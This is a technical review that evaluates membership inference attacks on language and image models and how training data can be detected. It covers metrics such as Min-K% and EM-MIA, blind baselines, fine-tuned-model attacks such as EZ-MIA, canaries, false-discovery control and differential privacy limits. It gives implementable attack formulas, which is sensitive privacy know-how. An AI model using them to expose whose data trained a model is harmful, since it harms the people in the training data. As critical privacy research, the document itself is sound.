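L(x) = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_i | x_<i)

Here p(x_i | x_<i) is the probability the model assigns to token x_i given the tokens before it. Many papers report perplexity, which is e^L and ranks texts in the same order as L.

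Repetitive or formulaic text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. The Zlib metric is meant to correct for this by dividing the loss by the text's size in bytes after compression with zlib, a standard program. Repetitive text compresses well, so the division raises its score relative to other texts. This crudely calibrates the score for each example, using the compressor instead of a shadow model.

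Min-K% averages log p over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, often 20%. The idea is that a text outside the training data is more likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability.

Min-K%++ also takes into account what else the model expected at each position:

z_i = (log p(x_i | x_<i) − μ_i) / σ_i

μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by their probabilities. The score is the average of the lowest K% of the z_i. Suppose the actual token has a probability of 0.05. If the model gave the remaining 0.95 to one other word, z is −4.4. If it gave 0.15 to one word and 0.05 to each of 16 others, z is only −0.4, because no word was likely there. Min-K% treats the two positions the same.

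All four metrics require token probabilities, which many commercial services don't return. None of them uses μ_out, the average score from models not trained on the text.

### What 128 shadow models can find

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker with a very large compute budget could learn. They trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models on C4, a collection of web pages, and attacked them using LiRA with 128 shadow models. They trained each model on a random half of a larger pool, so members and non-members came from the same distribution.

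Training in the main test made one pass over 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a fixed amount of computation.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results across model sizes, since the data grew in proportion to the model. They suspect the results varied because of small differences between training runs, and the learning rate also seems to matter. When the amount of data stayed the same, larger models leaked more.

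A shortage of shadow models doesn't explain the low AUCs. For the 140-million-parameter model, going from 4 to 64 shadow models raised the AUC from 0.594 to 0.678, but doubling from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%. Repeating the training data had a much larger effect. The AUC for a 44-million-parameter model was 0.620 after one pass over its data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. In another run, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

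The most confident guesses were also unreliable. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from random selection. Longer texts and texts from late in training were easier to identify. For many members, though, the chance of a correct answer was close to 50% and changed with the random order of the training data.

Hayes and colleagues regard these results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting. The bound is empirical, because nobody has proved that LiRA is the best possible attack. The models are also small by current standards. Still, if an attacker with no shadow models gets a much higher AUC on one-pass pretraining data, that result needs some explanation.

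### EM-MIA

*Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called EM-MIA. It uses no shadow models or membership labels, yet its AUC is about 0.97 on WikiMIA, a popular benchmark made from Wikipedia articles.

It builds on an earlier attack, ReCaLL, which puts a known non-member p in front of the candidate x and computes

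ReCaLL_p(x) = LL(x | p) / LL(x)

LL, the average log-probability per token, is negative, so a ratio above 1 means the prefix made the candidate harder to predict. If a prefix changes one text's average from −2.0 to −2.4, the ratio is 1.2, while a text that stays at −3.0 has a ratio of 1.0. ReCaLL treats the text with the higher ratio as more likely to be a member, on the assumption that an unfamiliar prefix disrupts memorised text more than other text.

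An attacker without labels has no known non-members to use as prefixes. Kim and colleagues therefore tried every text in WikiMIA as a prefix, using the true labels to see how well each one worked. Non-members often gave AUCs above 0.7, while members gave AUCs near 0.5. How well a text works as a prefix is therefore a clue to its own membership, and EM-MIA uses this as follows:

1. The attacker computes the ReCaLL ratio for every pair of candidates, with one as the prefix and the other as the text. A pool of 1,000 gives about a million ratios.
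2. Each candidate gets a starting membership score, normally from Min-K%++.
3. The attacker provisionally labels the half of the pool with the higher scores as members and the other half as non-members.
4. For each candidate used as a prefix, the attacker measures how well its ratios separate the provisional members from the provisional non-members. The resulting AUC is the candidate's prefix score.
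5. Good prefixes are probably non-members, so the attacker replaces each membership score with minus the prefix score.
6. The attacker repeats steps 3 to 5, which need no further queries. Kim and colleagues ran ten rounds, though the scores usually settled within five.

The attacker alternates between guessing the labels and re-estimating the quantities that depend on them, as when fitting a Gaussian mixture. Splitting the pool at the median in step 3 assumes that half the candidates are members. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing rankings instead.

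Kim and colleagues built a second benchmark, OLMoMIA, from OLMo-7B, a model whose developers published its training data and the order in which they used it. Members came from the first 100,000 training steps, and non-members came from steps after the 400,000th, which the attacked versions of the model had not reached. They sorted each group into 50 clusters by meaning, then varied how similar the members and non-members were.

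| Test | Members and non-members | Min-K%++ AUC | EM-MIA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Articles from before 2017 and from 2023 onwards | 0.751 | 0.969 |
| OLMoMIA Easy | Least similar pair of clusters | 0.594 | 0.974 |
| OLMoMIA Medium | Pair of clusters with middling similarity | 0.457 | 0.998 |
| OLMoMIA Mix-1 | Random members, non-members from one cluster | 0.500 | 0.808 |
| OLMoMIA Mix-2 | Members from one cluster, random non-members | 0.532 | 0.771 |
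| OLMoMIA Random | Both random | 0.519 | 0.509 |
| OLMoMIA Hard | Most similar pair of clusters | 0.514 | 0.502 |

These figures are for texts of 128 tokens, and the WikiMIA row averages six models.

In the OLMoMIA tests, EM-MIA was almost perfect when the members and non-members covered different subjects, but did no better than guessing on the random texts. All the tests use the same model and the same definition of membership, so if EM-MIA detected memorisation, it should have done at least somewhat better than guessing on the random texts too. The most likely explanation is that it separates the two kinds of text in the pool, whatever makes them different. For example, a prefix about the events of 2023 may simply make other texts about 2023 easier to predict.

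Real pools can also contain such differences, as Kim and colleagues argue, but an attacker can't tell whether the difference in a particular pool matches membership. Like clustering, EM-MIA also has trouble telling which group contains the members. In one WikiMIA run, the AUC fell almost to 0 because the attack separated the groups very well but labeled the members as non-members.

### Classifiers that never query the model

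WikiMIA's members and non-members are easy to tell apart without any language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed this for WikiMIA and seven other datasets. They used three simple methods, none of which queries the target:

- Extract the dates from a text and call it a member if they are all early enough.
- Train a classifier on which words a text contains, ignoring their order. This is a bag-of-words classifier.
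- Search for the words, phrases or characters that are much more common in members than in non-members.

They trained the word-based methods on 80% of the labelled examples and tested them on the rest.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
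| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, the bag-of-words result implies an AUC of at least 0.90, compared with 0.839 for the best published attack that Das and colleagues found. The date rule, which needs no training, alone reached a TPR of 52.3%, also above the best attack.

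Careful matching often left other clues to membership. In LAION-MI, the non-members' captions were machine-translated into English, so they almost never contained stray Russian letters, while a few of the members' captions did. The Gutenberg set included only books from 1850 to 1910, but Project Gutenberg changed its preface format after adding the members and before adding the non-members. Even with the book text alone, the word search found 16.6% of the members at an FPR of 1%. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to mention GPT-4 or carry a certain conference's file name.

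When a method that doesn't use the model scores as high as the attacks do, a high score on that dataset is no evidence that an attack got any information from the model. The comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger, because some of the margins in the table are tiny and the bag-of-words classifier used labels that many of the published attacks didn't. It also doesn't prove that the published attacks used these clues.

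### Why clustering is especially exposed

A loss threshold detects a distribution shift only if the shift changes the loss, while clustering can detect any large difference in the feature vectors, and richer vectors can differ in more ways. Das and colleagues plotted WikiMIA's texts using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and uses no labels. Members and non-members formed distinguishable clusters, so an attacker could recover much of the split between them by clustering the texts alone.

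Membership alone is unlikely to produce clusters like these in a pretrained model. The best AUC in Hayes and colleagues' main test was 0.70. If members' and non-members' scores follow bell curves of equal height and width, that AUC puts the centres about 0.74 standard deviations apart, and the combined scores would form two humps only if the centres were more than 2 apart. So if an attacker's pool of possible pretraining texts splits cleanly into two groups, the split probably reflects dates, subjects or formatting, and is a poor sign that the attack has worked.

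### Matched members and non-members

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these clues. They worked with OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data, and chose non-members from the same sources as the members. They rejected a non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared anywhere in the training data. They then searched the training data for a set of members that matched the non-members in word frequencies and text lengths and, where possible, in dates and quality scores. A bag-of-words classifier did no better than guessing on the matched sets, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52 in each of the nine kinds of text.

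The table compares their averages over four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with Kim and colleagues' averages on WikiMIA. The two columns use different target models.

| Attack | AUC on WikiMIA | AUC on OLMo-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Zlib | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| EM-MIA | 0.97 | 0.57 |

Attacks that did better on WikiMIA tended to get worse by more on the matched texts. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, performed best of the 15 unsupervised attacks that Shi and colleagues tested. Mattern and colleagues' attack, which compares a text with near-copies of it, scored 0.59.

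Results on OLMo-Detect also vary widely by kind of text. The eight attacks with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 averaged 0.86 on problems from purpose-built mathematics collections and 0.59 on everything else. They did no better than guessing on academic papers. The number of copies in the training data doesn't explain this difference, since the web pages appeared nine times on average and gave an AUC of 0.62, while one mathematics set appeared 1.5 times and gave 0.74. A possible explanation is that the models also trained on reworded versions of the same problems, which a count of exact copies would miss.

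The test sets are fairly small. With 150 members and 150 non-members, as for the web pages, chance alone can easily shift an AUC by 0.03. But the advantage of the mathematics problems is much larger than that, and one of the sets was just as easy to detect in the newer OLMo 3 models. Even simple attacks can therefore detect some training data from the later stages of development, though they mostly fail on ordinary web text.

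The average AUC of the unsupervised attacks rose modestly with model size, from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion.

Shi and colleagues then restored the distribution shift by choosing members at random and keeping the same non-members. EM-MIA's AUC changed the most, rising by 0.42 on mathematical web pages. On the same pages, the loss attack's AUC rose by 0.29 and Zlib's fell by 0.31, so a distribution shift can hide a real signal as well as create a false one.

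Membership labels hardly helped either. The best attack trained on labelled examples had an AUC of 0.68, the same as Zlib, and its AUC fell to 0.61 when the labels came from other kinds of text. For pretrained models, the main obstacle therefore seems to be a weak signal rather than a lack of labels.

### Attacks on internal activations

Makhija and colleagues argue that the membership signal is stronger inside the model than in its output. Their white-box attack, memTrace, runs a text through the model and records how confident the predictions are at each layer, how widely each part of the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, and how much the internal representation changes between layers. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this gives 2,085 numbers per text. They report an average AUC of 0.85 on popular benchmarks. *AttenMIA* (2026) also proposes detecting membership from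 attention patterns.

memTrace isn't unsupervised. The attacker trains a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on texts of known membership. Makhija and colleagues used 80% of each dataset for training and tested on the rest.

Three of their datasets, WikiMIA, BookMIA and arXivTection, have the kind of date shift that Das and colleagues describe. The others come from MIMIR, Duan and colleagues' benchmark, which takes its members from the training portion of the Pile, a large public text collection, and its non-members from the test portion, so there is no built-in difference in date. On MIMIR's Wikipedia texts, memTrace had an AUC of 0.89 against the 1-billion-parameter model, while the loss attack had 0.50. An AUC of 0.89 would be striking, since LiRA stayed below 0.70 on every model in Hayes and colleagues' main test, including the largest, which was about the same size as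 the model memTrace attacked.

Meta trained LLaMA-7B on its own mix of public sources, not on the Pile, and had no reason to leave out the texts in the Pile's test portion. MIMIR's labels should therefore reveal almost nothing about what LLaMA trained on. Yet memTrace's AUC against LLaMA was 0.90 on Wikipedia, 0.80 on PubMed Central and 0.85 on Hacker News, about as high as against the models that did train on the Pile. This suggests that the random forest learned to recognise some difference between the texts labelled as members and those labelled as non-members, rather than signs that a model had trained on them.

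MIMIR's filtering may have created such a difference, because it removes non-members that overlap heavily with the training data but doesn't filter the members in the same way. On computer code, a stricter filter raised memTrace's AUC against the 1-billion-parameter model from 0.73 to 0.84. Makhija and colleagues take this to mean that overlap makes membership harder to detect, but the stricter filter also makes the non-members less like the members. They didn't run a classifier that doesn't use the model, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

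### Fine-tuned models

The evidence for fine-tuned models is much stronger. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, present an attack, EZ-MIA, that compares a fine-tuned model with the public model the developer started from. It looks only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. At each of these it computes

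δ_t = log p_target(x_t) − log p_original(x_t)

and then divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases:

EZ = Σ max(δ_t, 0) / Σ max(−δ_t, 0)

If four such positions have changes of +0.6, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, EZ is 0.9/0.3, or 3. A training step raises a token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, so the increase is largest where the model was wrong. Only members get this increase directly, although training can also raise scores in related texts.

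For each test, Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 10,000 texts of 128 tokens, with up to three passes. The non-members were another 10,000 texts sampled from the same dataset. They didn't run a model-free classifier to check for a distribution shift between the two groups, but the shared source makes one unlikely. They fine-tuned all the parameters of GPT-2, but for Llama-2, which has 7 billion parameters, they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

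| Target | Dataset | Loss AUC | EZ-MIA AUC | EZ-MIA TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all parameters | Wikipedia articles | 0.725 | 0.984 | 66.3% |
| GPT-2, all parameters | AG News | 0.742 | 0.950 | 39.4% |
| GPT-2, all parameters | XSum news articles | 0.742 | 0.993 | 82.6% |
| Llama-2, LoRA | Wikipedia articles | 0.553 | 0.771 | 9.4% |
| Llama-2, LoRA | AG News | 0.691 | 0.961 | 46.7% |
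| Llama-2, LoRA | XSum news articles | 0.579 | 0.840 | 17.6% |

The gap between the two models comes mainly from the fine-tuning method. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama-2's parameters on XSum, EZ-MIA found 99.0% of the members at an FPR of 1%, compared with only 1.5% for GPT-2 fine-tuned with LoRA. More training data also weakened the attacks. For another model fine-tuned with LoRA, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 250,000 texts lowered EZ-MIA's AUC from 0.870 to 0.724 and the loss attack's from 0.583 to 0.542.

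EZ-MIA requires no training, but like Joseph and Hoshen's comparison with the original Stable Diffusion, it needs the model from before fine-tuning. In a smaller test, using a different public model as the reference lowered the AUC from 0.895 to 0.789. An attacker with only the fine-tuned model has to rely on metrics like the loss, which detected between 2.0% and 5.5% of the members on fully fine-tuned GPT-2 at an FPR of 1%.

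Ilić and colleagues tested other models and datasets, where a high AUC didn't always mean that the attack could identify members with confidence. On company emails from Enron, EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.886 against a model with 8 billion parameters, but it found only 3.3% of the members at an FPR of 1%.

An attacker who has the original model and enough compute for some training can also learn from the candidate pool. *DF-MIA* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the candidates, with more repeats of those that a simpler attack marks as probably non-members. It also changes some words in the most heavily repeated candidates, in case they are members that the target never learned well. It then subtracts the copy's loss on each candidate from the target's. Non-members tend to have a higher loss on the target than on the copy, because only the copy trained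 on them.

This attack uses one shadow model but no auxiliary data. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters fine-tuned on AG News, its AUC was 0.879. The plain loss gave 0.738, and subtracting the original model's loss gave 0.786. An attacker who fine-tuned the shadow model on a similar public dataset got 0.821, so in this test the unlabelled pool was more useful than auxiliary data.

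## Error rates when no membership labels are known

Researchers who test an attack know which candidates are members, so they can count its mistakes. A real attacker sees only which candidates the attack flags, and has no known non-members for measuring the false positive rate or known members for measuring the true positive rate.

What the attacker can measure is the share of the pool that the attack flags:

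flagged share = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Here π is the share of members in the pool. One measurement can't settle three unknowns. In each of these invented pools, the attack flags 30% of the candidates:

| Members in the pool | TPR | FPR | Flagged candidates that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| 0% | none to find | 30% | 0% |

The attacker would see the same result every time and couldn't tell a perfect attack from a worthless one.

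### Precision and the share of members

The last column of that table is the precision:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The k-means example with eight candidates had a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%. At those rates, precision is 75% if half the pool are members. If only one candidate in 40 is a member, a pool of 4,000 holds 100 members. The attack would flag 75 of them along with 975 of the 3,900 non-members, so its precision would be about 7%.

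The formula is easier to use as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

For 95% precision in a pool with one member in 40, the TPR has to be 741 times the FPR. An attack that finds 75% of the members could then wrongly flag only about one non-member in 1,000. (This treats the two rates as fixed. Clustering sets its boundary from the pool itself, so its rates also change with the share of members.)

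Jebreel and colleagues recalculated the precision of published attacks for pools in which 10% of the records are members. The precision of Shokri and colleagues' shadow-model attack on CIFAR-100 fell from 97% to 78%. For another attack, which found 7.3% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%, precision fell from 98.65% to 89.02%. Of 61 combinations of attack and dataset, 16 met their standard of 95% precision. Several of the others lacked the figures needed for the calculation, so the true number may be higher.

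### BlindMI in an unequal pool

Unlike most researchers, Hui and colleagues tested an attack without shadow models, BlindMI, on pools with far more non-members than members. They attacked CIFAR-100 classifiers, gave every attack each candidate's correct class, and raised the number of non-members per member to 39. At that ratio, BlindMI's F1 score was 57.5%, while earlier attacks scored below 30%. Calling every candidate a member would score about 5%.

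If the attack found every member, an F1 score of 57.5% would mean a precision of only 40%, so three in five of the records it labeled as members would be non-members. That score is still higher than BlindMI's results on the balanced test would suggest. There it found 98.9% of the members with an FPR of about 10%, and those rates would give an F1 score of only 34% in the unequal pool. The FPR must therefore have been lower in the unequal pool, and Hui and colleagues don't explain why.

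The test covered only the badly overfitted CIFAR-100 targets. With the error rates it had on the retina images, BlindMI would have a precision of about 5% when there are 39 non-members for each member.

### LiRA with thresholds from shadow models

Shadow models don't fully solve the problem either. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) gave the attacker 256 shadow models and data from the target's distribution, but no membership labels for the target. For each shadow model, the attacker found the threshold that gave an FPR of 0.001%, then used the median of those thresholds on the target.

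Most earlier tests chose the threshold using the target's own membership labels. With about 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.001% amounts to a quarter of one image, so a threshold that meets this rate on those labels allows no false positives. Precision is therefore 100% by construction, whatever the share of members.

Jebreel and Sánchez also varied how they trained the targets. With the original recipe for CIFAR-10, the average loss was 71 times as high on test images as on training images. Stronger augmentation, dropout and weight decay cut that ratio to 1.9 without lowering test accuracy. A third kind of target started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the average results of online LiRA with realistic thresholds.

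| Target | Test accuracy | TPR | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original recipe | 93.6% | 3.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 94.1% | 0.22% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 97.0% | 0.08% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| Traffic signs, original recipe | 98.7% | 0.03% | 91.6% | 71.8% | 59.1% |
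| Traffic signs, pretrained | 98.9% | 0.04% | 56.9% | 32.5% | 26.2% |

LiRA remains precise against the overfitted CIFAR-10 model even when only 1% of the pool are members. It is much less reliable against the better models, which a company would rather deploy.

These averages also make the attack look better than it is. For the CIFAR-10 models with less overfitting, the average FPR was 0.033%, over 30 times the intended rate, with a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points. The threshold evidently worked on most targets and failed badly on a few. If 1% of the images in each pool were members and an attacker combined the flagged images from all the targets, the average TPR and FPR imply that only about 6% of the flagged images would be members. An attacker with one target cannot tell whether the threshold has failed on it. Estimating a single variance for all images kept the average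 FPR at 0.002% and the precision at 80.1%.

Chance also affected which images were flagged. Jebreel and Sánchez ran the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seeds. Across these runs, 4,833 images were flagged as exposed at least once, but only 367 were flagged every time. LiRA's ranking of the images varied less between runs than the set of images above the threshold.

### The argument that membership inference proves nothing

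Precision matters most when someone makes an accusation. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) consider an author or publisher who wants to convince a judge that a developer trained on their work. They argue that no membership inference attack, however good, can provide convincing evidence against a large commercial model.

They treat the accusation as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the developer collected the work x but left it out before training the model f. The accuser computes some score T(f, x), such as the loss, and rejects the null hypothesis if the score falls in a chosen range S. The false positive rate is

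FPR = Pr[T(f, x) is in S], where f was trained without x

The probability is over the randomness of training, with x held fixed. To measure it, the accuser would have to train the model many times without x. The accuser doesn't know the rest of the training data or the training method, and couldn't afford even one run.

Accusers usually estimate the false positive rate (FPR) by testing the attack on other works that are certainly non-members. This is the problem of per-example calibration again, since a low FPR over many works needn't hold for the one in dispute. Zhang and colleagues give an example. Suppose that models trained without the disputed work x have a loss of 0 on x half the time and 1 the other half, while their loss on every other non-member is always 1. An accuser who treats a loss below 0.5 as proof of membership will find no false positives among the other works, but the true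 FPR for x is 50%.

The other works may also differ from x in date or style. Some researchers avoid this by comparing texts published just before the model's cut-off date with texts published just after it. Zhang and colleagues object that this works only for texts near the cut-off, and that the stated date may be wrong. The developer may also have collected that source a year earlier, in which case none of the tested texts are members even though the model trained on older ones.

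Comparing a published work with its unpublished drafts can produce false positives, because other texts repeat details from the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia and news articles, but not the books, would still assign a much higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter". Comparing the published book with the Leo Osborne draft would therefore wrongly suggest that the developer had trained the model on the book.

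Near-copies cause a similar problem. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks frequently flag non-members as members when they closely resemble one. A developer in court could discredit an auditor by showing that the attack makes this error.

I find the argument strong as far as it goes, but it concerns proof.

 

Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference for testing privacy defences, where researchers train the models themselves and can retrain them without x. They also accept it for choosing which model outputs to check by hand, because a few false positives only waste time.

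### Random canaries

Zhang and colleagues also describe a test whose FPR the accuser can calculate without training anything. Before publishing, the accuser draws one string at random from a large set X and hides it in the work, for instance in a web page's code. Later, the accuser computes the model's loss on every string in X and ranks them. If the hidden string is among the k lowest losses, the accuser concludes that the model trained on it. Then

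FPR ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of strings. With 1,000 strings and k = 10, the FPR is at most 1%.

The bound holds for any model because at most k strings can be in the top k. If the model never trained on the hidden string, the random draw was independent of the model, so the chance that it picked one of those k strings is at most k/|X|. Odd behavior on some strings doesn't break the bound, because the accuser was unlikely to have drawn one of them.

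This test requires only the target model, but it must be planned in advance, so it can't help a patient whose scan is already in a hospital's files. The accuser must draw the string uniformly at random, and nobody may copy it into other texts that the developer might collect. A low false positive rate (FPR) doesn't guarantee that the test will detect anything, because a model that saw the string once may have learned almost nothing about it.

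Watermarks use the same idea. A random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the publisher slightly favours green ones. A model trained on the text tends to learn this preference, and Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected it when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. For works already published, they recommend getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. If a short prompt has a vast number of plausible continuations, a model that never saw the passage has almost no chance of producing it exactly.

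### Controlling false discoveries

An attacker with real non-members can limit the false discovery rate without knowing what share of the candidates are members. This rate is the expected share of flagged candidates that are non-members, so it corresponds to one minus the precision. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds this control to existing attacks.

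The attacker sets aside some non-members for calibration and gives each candidate a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration examples that look at least as much like members) / (1 + number of calibration examples)

If 4 of 999 calibration examples look at least as much like members as the candidate does, the candidate's p-value is 0.005. A non-member has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less if it and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

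With thousands of candidates, a 1% error rate still produces many false accusations, so the attacker adjusts the p-values. After sorting all n of them from smallest to largest, the adjusted value for the candidate in position t is

p_adj = the smallest value of (n / m) × p_(m) over all positions m ≥ t, capped at 1

The attacker flags every candidate whose adjusted p-value is at or below a chosen level α. In a pool of 4,000, for example, only about 4 candidates should fall below a cut-off of p = 0.001 even if all of them are non-members. If 40 do, at most about 10% of them should be false positives. This limit applies on average, so the share of false positives in an individual pool can be higher.

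The method needs much more than access to the target model. Zhao and colleagues assume auxiliary data from the target's distribution and use part of it to train shadow models, which they call surrogate models. Their version of LiRA uses 64 of these models. Made-up examples can't replace the calibration data unless the target responds to them exactly as it does to real non-members.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with half the pool non-members, Zhao and colleagues set α to 0.15 and measured a false discovery rate of 0.145. This is nearly twice the rate guaranteed by their theorem, which is α times the share of non-members, or 0.075, although they call the result close to the guarantee. A likely reason for the gap is that the calibration scores come from the surrogate models and the candidates' scores from the target, so the two aren't quite exchangeable. An attacker with suitable non-members could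 avoid this by running them through the target, which would also make surrogate models unnecessary for a simple metric such as the loss.

### Testing a whole dataset

Scores that are too weak to classify one example can still distinguish a large group of members from a large group of non-members. Suppose members' scores average only 0.1 standard deviations higher than non-members'. A single score is almost useless for telling whether an example is a member. But with 2,000 examples in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.1 is easy to detect.

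Dataset inference uses this by comparing a suspect collection with a held-out collection from the same distribution. Averaging magnifies any other difference between the collections just as much, so the held-out data must match the suspect data very closely. Zhang and colleagues aimed their objection to unpublished drafts at this method. Dataset inference also tests only whether the developer used the collection, but a court may want to know how much of it the developer used. An earlier method, DUCI, estimates that share but needs shadow models as well as held-out data.

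NU-DUI, the mixture method from *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, replaces both with synthetic images:

1. The auditor uses a public image generator to make a reworked version of every suspect image. These versions are the synthetic non-members.
2. The auditor passes the original suspect images through the generator's autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds them. This gives them some of the same artificial traces as the synthetic images.
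3. The auditor queries the target with both sets and computes a feature vector for each image.
4. In the version described here, a classifier learns to separate the two sets and reduces each vector to one score.
5. The auditor compares the two sets of scores and finds the largest share of the suspect set that non-members could account for. The rest is the estimated share of members.

The generator must be a different type of model from the target. Diffusion models assign unusually low losses to images that another diffusion model has reworked, so those images would look like members.

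The last step uses histograms. If h_U(s) is the share of suspect images in score range s, and h_N(s) is the same for the synthetic non-members, the auditor finds the largest π_N for which

h_U(s) − π_N × h_N(s) ≥ −δ in every range

Here δ is a small allowance for noise, and the estimated share of members is 1 − π_N. In this invented example, δ is zero:

| Score range | Synthetic non-members | Suspect images | Ratio |
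|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 42% | 0.7 |
| Middle | 30% | 27% | 0.9 |
| High | 10% | 31% | 3.1 |

The smallest ratio is 0.7, so non-members can make up at most 70% of the suspect set, and the estimate is 30% members. The estimate is correct only if no members have low scores. If some do, they raise the share of the suspect set in that range, and the estimate is too low. The paper reverses this condition, requiring scores that only members get, but that wouldn't make the formula give the right answer.

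### How far off the estimates are

The tests used five image generators trained on ImageNet, for which the true members are known. Each suspect set had 1,000 images, and the share of members varied up to 100%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for one of the four estimators tested.

| Target | Real held-out non-members | Synthetic non-members only | Synthetic, with step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
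| RAR-XL | 4.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| RAR-XXL | 5.9 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| VAR-24 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| VAR-30 | 3.6 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| DiT-RF (diffusion) | 6.6 | 13.0 | 21.9 |

An average error of about 10 points is small enough to distinguish a collection the developer used almost entirely from one the developer barely used. The errors were sometimes much larger, reaching 52 points on the diffusion model with another estimator. Step 2 made little difference on three targets, helped on one, and made the diffusion model's error much worse, so these figures don't support the paper's claim that the step closes most of the gap to real non-members.

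The tests also left out suspect sets with no members, the case that matters most to an innocent developer. With errors of this size, an estimate of 10% is weak evidence that the developer used any of the suspect data. The error also depends on how heavily the generator reworks the images. On two targets, lowering the strength setting from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the average error from 10.9 to 22.0 points. An auditor in a real case couldn't detect this increase, because measuring the error requires knowing the true share of members.

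NU-DUI took 42.5 minutes on one A100 for RAR-XXL, whereas training a single shadow model would take an estimated 1,500 hours. An attacker who wants to judge individual images could use NU-DUI's estimate as π in the precision formula, but would still need a trustworthy FPR.

### The limit set by differential privacy

A developer can limit every attack in advance by training with differential privacy. This guarantees that including one example makes any possible outcome of training at most e^ε times as likely as it would otherwise be, plus a small allowance δ. "The attack answers 'member'" is one such outcome, so

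TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The limit holds however many shadow models or labelled examples the attacker has. With δ close to 0 and an FPR of 0.1%, ε = 1 caps the TPR at about 0.27%. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives a cap of about 298%, which is above 100% and so does not restrict the TPR.

The same formula caps precision, because the TPR can be at most e^ε times the FPR when δ is 0:

| Share of members in the pool | Highest precision at ε = 1 | Highest precision at ε = 8 |
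|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 40 | 6.5% | 98.7% |

At ε = 1, no attack could quite achieve even the k-means example's TPR of 75% at an FPR of 25%. Jebreel and Sánchez regard an ε of 1 or less as meaningful protection, but note that the added noise makes models less accurate, which discourages developers from adding it.

The guarantee applies to each example separately. If a patient has eight scans in the training set and ε is 1 for each scan, the limit on detecting whether the patient's scans were used is the one for ε = 8.
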